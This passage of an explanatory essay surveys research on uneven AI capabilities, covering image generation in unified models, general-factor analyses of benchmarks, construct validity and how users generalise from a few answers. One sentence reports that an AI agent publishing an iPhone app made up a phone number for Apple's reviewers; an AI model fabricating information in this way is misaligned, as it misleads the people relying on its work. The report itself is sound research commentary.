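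OpenAI's image models have improved on GenOlympiad with each release, from 5.2% for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9% for GPT-Image-2.5. But FLUX.2 dev, whose weights are public, scored 3.5%, the same as its predecessor. None of GenOlympiad's nine categories is about hands, so it doesn't show how often the best models still draw a sixth finger.

### Does learning to read images help a model make them?

If one network both reads and makes images, training it to read them might improve the ones it makes. Developers would like this to be true, because the model could then use its existing knowledge to make images.

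Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford tested this in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026). When they kept the amount of image-making practice fixed and added more and more training on describing images, the pictures improved steadily. When they kept the training on reading images fixed and added image-making practice, it made no clear difference to how well the model read images or handled language. Both experiments lengthened the training, so extra training alone can't explain why only one of them helped.

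They then used simple computer-made scenes of coloured shapes to test what carries over from reading to drawing. In one run, they removed every yellow object from the image-making data but kept the captions and questions about yellow objects. The model drew yellow things no better than a model trained without the colour at all. Shapes didn't carry over either. Sizes, positions and numbers of objects did to some extent. For example, a model that had only read about scenes with four or more objects drew them better than one trained without any such scenes. It seems that a model can learn how to arrange a scene from reading, but has to learn what each thing looks like by drawing it.

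Other results give more support for transfer in both directions. In *UnifiedVisual* (2025), adding more examples of either reading or making images improved the other skill. The training sets were small, with at most 120,000 examples of each kind, and the researchers had built them for this purpose.

The design of the network also matters. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. When all text and images went through the same weights, learning both tasks slightly improved reading but made the pictures less appealing. When all images went through a separate branch, learning both tasks raised the image-generation score on GenEval 2 from 57.6 to 63.5 but made reading worse. They then sent only the pictures that the model was making through the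 separate branch. That version scored 64.0 on GenEval 2 and matched or beat the others at reading. It also received some extra training in restoring partly hidden images, so the design may not explain all of the improvement.

In an experiment that bears directly on drawing by code, they trained one model to look at an icon and write its SVG code, another to read SVG code and produce the icon as an image, and a third to do both. The third was a little better at writing the code (81.7 against 80.6 on a measure of how closely the results matched) and much better at producing the image (86.5 against 80.2). It was also better at answering questions about what SVG code would look like without seeing it drawn, an ability Fable 5.2 lacked when it hid a label under a letter. Learning to make images might therefore help a language model predict how its drawing code will look, though the experiment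 used simple icons and a small model.

Wu and colleagues also compared a single network with a pair of specialist models on edits that take some reasoning. One specialist worked out what to change and the other changed the picture. The single network scored slightly higher on two benchmarks (18.9 vs. 16.7 and 68.3 vs. 66.5) but did worse on the logic puzzles. With gaps this small, a strong language model paired with a strong image model could still beat a mediocre model that does both.

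Even within one network, what a model learns through images may not be available in text. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) describes an effect called modal aphasia, in which a model can draw something it has learned but struggles to describe it in words. In the paper's own experiments, the researchers taught models facts that appeared only in the pictures they learned to make, then asked about those facts in text. The models could use some of this knowledge in their answers, but how much varied a lot between models and kinds of fact.

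### What pictures cost in text

A network has a limited number of weights, so learning to make images may leave less room for language. Zhou and colleagues measured this with a 0.76-billion-parameter model. It averaged 53.7% on text benchmarks when trained on text alone. When trained on the same amount of text plus an equal amount of image data, it averaged 51.7% with diffusion and 48.9% with image tokens. About two points of the larger drop came from other changes needed to keep the token-based system's training stable.

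The effect of image training on text prediction depends on how complex the images are. The Meta and Oxford researchers found that learning to produce plain coloured backgrounds or pure noise made a model better at predicting text than training on text alone, while learning to produce real photographs and video made it slightly worse. They also found that text and images interfered less with each other when they had separate feed-forward layers, which process each token by itself, but shared the layers that connect tokens.

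All these models are tiny compared with the ones people use, and a larger network should have more capacity to learn both text and images. Zhou and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model matched Llama 1 on text, so the loss from also learning images was already hard to detect at that size. But a company that earns most of its money from code has to weigh even a small loss in coding ability against the benefit of making pictures, which its customers can get from another model for about 13 cents each, the price of the stills in the film.

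## Is there a general ability behind the uneven scores, and will the gaps close?

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 that the two rankings are unrelated. Correlations were nearly as high between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between tests from the same category (0.79).

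People's scores on different tests are also correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a single general intelligence, which he called g. By the same reasoning, language models should have a general ability too, but that seems hard to reconcile with a model that finds subtle bugs yet miscounts coffee mugs.

### Uneven in the same places

Suppose four imaginary models take three tests:

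| Model | Code | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| B | 55% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 75% | 65% | 15% |
| D | 90% | 85% | 20% |

A model that scores higher than another on one of the three tests also scores higher on the other two, and the correlation between each pair of tests is above 0.99. Yet every model scores much lower on the puzzles than on the other two tests.

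Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could account for such correlations. It first rescales each test by subtracting the models' average score and dividing by their standard deviation. With a single factor, it then describes each rescaled score as

z = λ × g + e

Here g is the model's level on the general factor, λ is the test's loading, which measures how closely the test follows that factor, and e is everything else that affected the score. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. In the imaginary data, one factor explains more than 99% of the variance. Several researchers use a closely related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible.

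Subtracting the models' average before the analysis removes any sign that all four are bad at puzzles. Model D's 20% is 1.3 standard deviations above the models' average. If people average 60% on the same puzzles, with a standard deviation of 20 points, D is also 2 standard deviations below the human average. The two findings are compatible because the general factor comes from comparing models with one another, while jaggedness is measured against people.

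If every model scores zero on a test, that test has no effect on the factor, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. This would happen, for example, with a test of making photorealistic images of harbours if all the models could output only text.

A single number can even produce an uneven profile by itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and predict the score as

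score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

With α = 2, a model with a capability of 2 scores 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 3. If people find the two benchmarks equally hard, the model looks jagged, even though a single ability produced both scores. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on average.

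*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) confirmed a general factor through a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks, but also found uneven abilities. The researchers gave ten models text and image versions of three tests that psychologists use with people, and the models did worse with images on all three. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added the same information as text. The format made no significant difference to the scores of the eleven people who took that test.

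### How much does one factor explain?

In the first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively. Models with instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so a change that improves one ability may harm another.

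With so few models, the three-factor description fitted the data poorly. The factors were also correlated (0.51 between comprehension and reasoning), so a general factor could still be behind them.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used far more data in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, many of them near-copies, and kept 591 that were reasonably distinct. The mean correlation between the twelve tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

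Part of the difference may come from the tests. Many of them had hundreds of questions, which makes the scores more precise than a person's, since people get tired. On the six tests with at most 52 questions, the mean correlation fell to 0.63. Ilić and Gignac also acknowledge that the tests were fairly similar, which could inflate the factor. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and none tested spatial ability.

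In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that one principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores across 77 models that had only been pretrained. The first three components together explained about 97%, with the second emphasising mathematics and coding and the third mostly programming. The researchers used such component scores from weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, so a general factor can be useful for forecasting even if nobody knows what causes it.

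The highest figure comes from a small sample. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. He then split the models by period, using four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
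| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer reads the decline as a sign that models began to specialise when developers trained them to reason at length. That may be true, but four models are too few to show it. Random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. Correlations also weaken when all the models are close to full marks, because small chance differences then decide their order. Krakauer calls the results provisional.

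### What else could produce the factor?

Progress over time is one possible explanation for the correlation between scores. A model from 2019 scores lower than a model from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample that includes both will show strong correlations whatever the tests measure. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to correlate more for this reason.

Size could have a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. One factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is mostly a proxy for size.

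The numbers don't quite support that. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about the human level. Kearns then built size into the factor analysis and also allowed for scores flattening out near the guessing rate and near 100%. The dominant factor split into two large ones and a smaller one. But it split in almost the same way when Kearns allowed for the flattening and left size out, so size can't have been the reason. (Some of the remaining correlation may still be due to scale, since two networks with the same number of parameters can get very different amounts of training.)

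A general factor can appear even without a general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests only need to draw on overlapping sets of small skills to produce one. Suppose each test uses a random 700 out of 1,000 unrelated, equally important skills. Two tests will share about 490 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 490/700, or 0.7. In language models, the small skills could be facts and procedures learned from the same web pages. Krakauer points out that developers train on overlapping data and also try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

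Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, many abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

In that analysis, which used benchmarks from 2023 onwards, the first component explained about half the variance. A second, borderline significant component gave positive weights to tests of operating a computer and doing office tasks, and negative weights to tests of understanding video, predicting simple physics from pictures, and the hardest mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were among the lowest.

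Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in much the same data. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better than predicted.

Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic was focusing on coding agents and its models were strong mainly in that area. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but the unevenness persists. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' general ranking but isn't in the top five on Humanity's First Exam, where most errors are visual.

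Training experiments are better evidence than correlations, because researchers can change one thing and see what else improves. The results suggest that ability is partly general and partly specific to each task. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved coding, but a model trained mainly on mathematics solved almost no zebra puzzles.

### Producing without understanding

A person who can write a good summary can normally recognise one too. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this holds for models. In one kind of test, the model produced an answer and separately had to choose the right answer from several candidates. In the other, it answered questions about something it had produced. Models sometimes outperformed people at producing, but consistently did worse at choosing and at answering the questions.

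This fits how language models learn, since pretraining rewards producing text, not judging it. The evidence from pictures is weaker because the image generator Midjourney made them and other models interpreted them. The comparison therefore can't show that a single model failed to understand its own images.

Later results don't all point the same way. One of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests shows a three-by-three grid of symbols with one cell missing, and the solver has to work out the rule and fill the gap. The models did the same problems with eight options to choose from and with a blank to fill in:

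| Accuracy on the symbol grids | Choosing from eight options | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| People (nine per format) | 43.0% | 44.4% |

GPT-5 did better at producing an answer than at recognising it, as the paradox predicts, but the other two models did worse. A model that is given options has a one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly, but this explains only part of the drop in their scores when they had to produce the answer. The researchers had also switched off extended reasoning for Claude and Grok on this test because it used up the output limit, so the pattern may reflect reasoning more than understanding.

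Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the opposite case, in which a model could explain and judge what it failed to produce. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. In people, these abilities develop together closely enough that a teacher can test one and assume the others, but a model needs a separate test for each.

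### Will the gaps close?

Mitchell and Sutskever regard poor generalisation as a fundamental problem. In The Yale Review, Mitchell connects it to how models learn. People are curious, try things out in the world and care what happens, whereas a language model learns passively from text. Her claim that skills predict one another in people but not in AI doesn't fit the correlations between skills, which are stronger across models than across people. Still, someone who expects a model's skills to go together the way a person's do will often be wrong.

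If poor generalisation is fundamental, then when developers close a gap by adding data or tools, a similar gap should remain nearby. Some gaps have followed this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 models drew every clock at the requested time, but GPT-Image-2.5 satisfied only 13% of GenOlympiad's prompts on counting and precision. Those prompts were much harder, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. GPT-5.4 solved nearly every Brainfuck problem when it could write programs to generate the code, but only 29 of 80 when it couldn't.

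Other gaps have shrunk on questions that were new to the models. Humanity's First Exam includes only questions that at least one model from spring 2026 got wrong, yet by November the best models answered nearly all of them correctly on a single try. It would be hard to do this by memorising particular questions. But one mistake in twenty attempts was enough to include a question, so the spring models may already have usually answered many of them correctly.

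People who expect scale to even out the scores can point to Ho and colleagues' formula. In the earlier example, raising the model's capability from 2 to 4 lifts its scores from 88% and 12% to 99.8% and 88%. The gap shrinks from 76 points to 12 without anyone working on the weaker task. This happens only if the harder task depends on the same ability and the model can produce the kind of output the task requires.

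The evidence on scale is mixed. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), the best scores on the first component rise with training compute, while those on the second and third stay almost flat. More compute therefore raises the general level but seems to do little to change a model's particular strengths. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models by four correlated skills, including mathematics and following instructions, and finds that they improve with scale at different rates. If so, scaling could widen some gaps and narrow others.

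Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, argues in her essay *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that the unevenness may persist because some tasks are much easier to check automatically than others, and some depend on context that a model can't easily get. The remaining weaknesses in code review and design fit this well. Running a test suite doesn't show whether a team needs a cache, and Fable's first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless. Better judge models could supply some of the missing training rewards, and access to more of a company's files could supply some of the context, but neither helps with a decision that nobody wrote down.

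Developers could also keep adding training data and rewards for one task after another. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this approach. In the contingent world, though, developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, so progress would stay broad only while they had the money. Giving a model tools is often cheaper. Claude couldn't make a photorealistic picture itself, but it directed a music video by sending text and drawings to other models. Tools help less when the model doesn't notice a mistake, as when Fable hid a label behind a letter.

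Readers can easily underestimate how many gaps have closed, because researchers replace tests that models have solved. Epoch AI also suspects that the benchmarks on which top models do badly get the most attention. A list of current failures will therefore always make models look uneven, even if the failures are becoming rarer or more obscure.

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that it may be limited to one stage of AI development, because a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to teach itself whatever it was bad at. Their index fell between two Gemini models, which is compatible with this possibility, but that result is based on only two tests.

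The index also caps high scores, so a model that exceeded the cap on every task would score zero, or perfectly smooth, even if it exceeded it by much more in code than in design.

A gap can also stop mattering without closing. In METR's 2025 comparison, the time horizon for operating a computer through its graphical interface was up to a hundred times shorter than the one for software. If both keep doubling at the same rate, the ratio will stay the same. But a model that can complete software projects that take a person 800 hours will then also be able to do eight-hour tasks in a graphical interface, which is long enough for a lot of office work.

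## What can a success or a failure on one task show about AI in general?

People usually generalize from "this model found this bug" to "AI can review code" or "AI is as good as an expert", and from a bad picture to "AI can't draw" or "AI doesn't understand what it sees". These claims differ in logical form, so they need different kinds of evidence.

### Can and cannot

"AI can do X" means that at least one system can do it, so one sound case proves it. For example, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent, a language model that works through a task with tools, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, release a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. The app went live, though a person had to step in once because the agent forgot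 where certain credentials were.

A case is good evidence only if the system did the work itself and the result is what it seems to be. Kapoor and colleagues warn that human help can make an agent look more independent than it was, and that an agent with internet access may find a ready-made answer. They therefore recommend publishing the logs. A successful run can also include undesirable steps. Their own logs showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

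One success shows that a task is feasible but says very little about how often the system would succeed. An agent that fails 95% of the time still has a one in twenty chance of succeeding on its first run. A longer run of successes narrows the range. If a system fails with probability p, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the usual 95% standard leaves open:

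(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

According to the statistical rule of three, a system's failure rate could still be about 10% after 30 successes without a failure. A system that fails one time in ten has a 4% chance of getting through 30 attempts without failing. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row.

The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the work the system will do later. With uneven models, this is often false. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam were concentrated in a few families of questions, so 30 right answers in another family would be no evidence of how well it does in those few.

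"AI cannot do X" means that no system can, so a single success refutes it. The published app refutes "agents can't publish apps", even if the next nine attempts fail. Failures are much weaker evidence that such a claim is true. Thirty failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of about 10%, and at that rate, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

A reason why a system must fail at a task is better evidence that it can't do the task than any number of failures. For example, a network that outputs only text can't produce a photograph, though the product around it may still supply one.

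### As good as an expert

Experts do many things, so "AI is as good as an expert" is a claim about an average, and somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose a model and a group of human specialists each do six tasks, and judges record how often the results are good enough to use. All the figures here are invented:

| Task | Model | Specialists | Weight for a software team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs | 90% | 70% | 40% |
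| Writing tests | 95% | 80% | 25% |
| Explaining code | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Using a graphical interface | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Judging a design | 40% | 75% | 5% |
| Making illustrations | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| **Average with equal weights** | 64.2% | 80.0% | |
| **Average with the team's weights** | 83.3% | 76.5% | |

The specialists are 16 points ahead when all tasks are weighted equally, but the model is 7 points ahead when the weights match how the team spends its time. Both choices are reasonable. *A Definition of AGI* weights its ten abilities equally, while a company deciding what to buy would sensibly base the weights on its own work.

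If the three coding tasks have equal weights, and so do the other three, the model comes out ahead only when the coding tasks get more than about 76% of the total weight. The choice of weights can change which side comes out ahead unless one side wins all six tasks.

The result also depends on who the model is compared with. The specialists are six kinds of worker, each doing only their own job. If one programmer did all six jobs, matching the specialists on five but producing a usable illustration only 10% of the time, the human average would fall to 68.3%, and the model would be 4 points behind.

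An average also lets strength in one task offset weakness in another, which may not be possible in real work. If a project needs an illustration, for example, finding more bugs in its code doesn't make up for not having one.

### When a failure hides an ability

A system may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965 between competence, the underlying knowledge that explains an ability, and performance, what a creature or machine does when it has to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error, because they know the right form.

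A baby who drops a favourite toy may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. Psychologists avoided this problem by measuring how long babies look at things. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that could be because of their vocal tracts. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

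The same method works for language models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways to test whether a model can distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". A tester can ask the model which sentence is better, or compare the probabilities it assigns to each. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the model doesn't also have to answer a question about grammar.

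Hu and Frank (2024) found in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that more demanding test methods lowered scores on analogies, word prediction and other tasks, especially for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the gap in knowledge between large and small models.

Comparisons with people can be unfair in a similar way. In one study of sentences with nested clauses, people did better than the models, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the test items. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

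Some failures disappear when the model gets more computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as often as the researchers choose. It had to fill in the missing word in a passage about someone who was making lamps out of glow sticks and jars, and needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights throughout, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

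Tools can make an even bigger difference, as they did when GPT-5.4 wrote programs in Brainfuck. A claim about what a model can do therefore means little unless it includes the conditions under which the model was tested.

But someone defending a model's abilities can always blame a failure on another obstacle. Researchers had this argument over letter puzzles, in which the solver sees ABC change to ABE and has to change MNO in the same way. Models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles, but did worse when testers scrambled the order of the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that puzzles with a scrambled alphabet require counting positions, which the models did badly without a program to help.

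Millière and Rathkopf think the counting problem could explain the gap. They may be right, and researchers can test this by supplying the program and seeing whether the failure goes away. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, as it was for Nim. A competence that never shows up in the result is also no use to someone who needs the whole task done.

### What "AI does not understand" claims

"AI does not understand" is a claim about how a system arrives at its answers. A high score alone can't refute it, because a system can get the right answers in more than one way. A silly mistake can't prove it either.

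Millière and Rathkopf compare two systems that answer addition problems. One looks up each sum in an enormous table, while the other has learned a method that works for any numbers. They give the same answers until someone asks for a sum that isn't in the table. Whether the second system can add depends on how widely its method works, not on whether children learn the same method at school.

Altering a familiar task can help show whether a model has learned a general method. GPT-4's trouble with addition in base 9, for instance, suggested that its method depended partly on familiar sums. But a model can have a general method that its answers don't reveal. Nanda and colleagues, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The network formed a general method while memorised answers were still causing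 errors on new sums, which the researchers could discover only by examining its internal computations.

Some people who say that AI doesn't understand are relying on a definition. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) discusses an influential argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. Bowman accepts this conclusion if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. But we can't infer from it how well such a model would translate a letter. By this definition, a system that translated flawlessly and had learned a rich internal model of the world entirely from text would still not have learned meaning. The argument also doesn't cover models trained on both text and images.

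It helps to ask the speaker what they expect the model to get wrong. If they can't name anything specific, no benchmark result will settle the disagreement.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Even a careful claim about "physics" or "reasoning" depends on how well the test measures physics or reasoning, which researchers call its construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which readers need to judge whether a difference between two models' scores could be due to chance.

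More than a quarter of the benchmarks took at least some questions from whatever source was handy. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing the AIME. Contestants can't use calculators, so the questions have numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a high score doesn't show that a model can cope with awkward ones. (The review involves judgment too. When two experts coded the same article, they agreed only moderately well.)

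In a valid set of tests, tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Kearns describes these two conditions as the core of the original idea of construct validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked them in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of which test capability. Capability tests with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", often agreed as closely as tests with the same label. One test of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

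We would expect this if a general factor drives most capability scores. A high score on a reasoning benchmark may therefore show little more than that the model is good in general, though this doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same thing. The result for BBQ-accuracy is more worrying, because companies often report no other bias test when they release a model.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) describes an audit of six physics benchmarks by physicists. Of the 308 errors they traced, 194 came from faulty questions or reference answers, 95 from the marking, and only 19 from the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and received no marks because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

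After the experts corrected the marking and repaired or removed faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, it rose from 32.3% to 87.5%.

The rise on Humanity's Last Exam looks more impressive than it is. The physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. They removed 86, which left 116 of the original 202. If the model had missed all 86 again, removing them would have raised its score from 47% to about 82%, even if the questions had been sound. The evidence that they were faulty is therefore the experts' reasons for removing them, not the higher score. The audit also can't have found faulty questions among those the model had answered "correctly".

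CritPt gives stronger evidence, because the experts examined 56 of its 70 problems regardless of how the model had done on them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone repaired a question, so most of the gap comes from how the answers were marked. However, the experts had to derive their own solutions because they had no access to the official ones.

### Claiming too much and too little

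In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue against treating a benchmark as a measure of general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms like the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

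Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated progress on these as progress towards general vision or language understanding. But the developers had mostly put together tasks that were easy to obtain, without a theory of what vision or language understanding consists of. Any finite dataset leaves things out, and the name of the test makes it hard to see what is missing.

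This is a good argument against the names, but a finite test can still help predict performance on tasks outside it. For instance, benchmark scores from weaker models helped researchers predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. Researchers still need to check such predictions against results, however grand the test's name is.

Bowman worries about the opposite mistake. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool reading-comprehension models. The best model they studied fell from 81 to 39 on a scale of 0 to 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a limitation of current systems.

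Because of publishing delays, anyone who reads papers on the weaknesses of language models alongside the latest announcements will compare the weaknesses of old models with the strengths of new ones. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on such weaknesses from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. When models change as fast as they did in 2026, even a six-month delay can mislead readers.

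Bowman also objects to drawing conclusions from absolute scores on questions that testers chose because a model had failed them. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. Humanity's Last Exam used a milder version of this selection.

Some researchers may stress the failures of AI in the hope of discouraging harmful uses. Bowman thinks this backfires, because a company that sees a system working well will stop trusting people who said it couldn't, and may then ignore their warnings about bias, even though those warnings could be right. He also criticises hype, including a 2018 paper that claimed a system could translate as well as humans.

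### How people generalise from a few answers

Most users form their opinion of a model from a few conversations rather than from benchmarks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how they do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task.

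For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. Wrong answers changed more minds than right ones. A model that the researchers trained on the responses predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect what people expected on a hard chemistry question but a wrong one would, which is a sensible way to judge a person.

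When people assume that a model that succeeds at one task can also do related ones, a more capable but uneven model can give them worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose users give the first model 100 arithmetic questions, because they can see that it can't do anything else, but trust the second with 100 questions of each of the three kinds. The first model gets everything right, while the second gets all the single-variable questions wrong, a third of its total.

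To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared how eight models performed with how people would expect them to perform. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The difference is small, and the expectations came from the trained predictor, not directly from people. Still, the result fits the idea that a strong model can lead people to trust it on questions where they shouldn't.

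In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people revised their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as probability theory prescribes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compared reactions to an AI that made mistakes on easy tasks with reactions to one that made them on hard tasks. Overall, the difference did not significantly affect how much people were willing to pay for the tool, but an exploratory analysis did find an effect among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Perhaps those who have heard that AI is uneven no longer conclude much from a mistake on an easy task.

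### Users who can't see the gaps

A user may know that a model is uneven but not know where it fails. The economist Joshua Gans works out the consequences in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He pictures the model's knowledge as a bridge whose pylons are tasks the model can do. Planks connect the pylons, and longer planks sag more.

Suppose the bridge alternates between gaps of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the way on the long gaps, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. The bridge is therefore unsafe for someone who can tolerate an average of 6 metres, even though the plain average is under that limit. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the bridge safe enough, although the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer gaps.

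In the full model, the value of using AI on a task is

value = 1 − σ² / q

where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and q is the user's tolerance for error, which is lower when the stakes are higher. Not using AI has a value of 0. If the known tasks lie at random along a line, with λ of them per unit of length, the average error is 1/(3λ). A user who can't tell good regions from bad ones should therefore adopt the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

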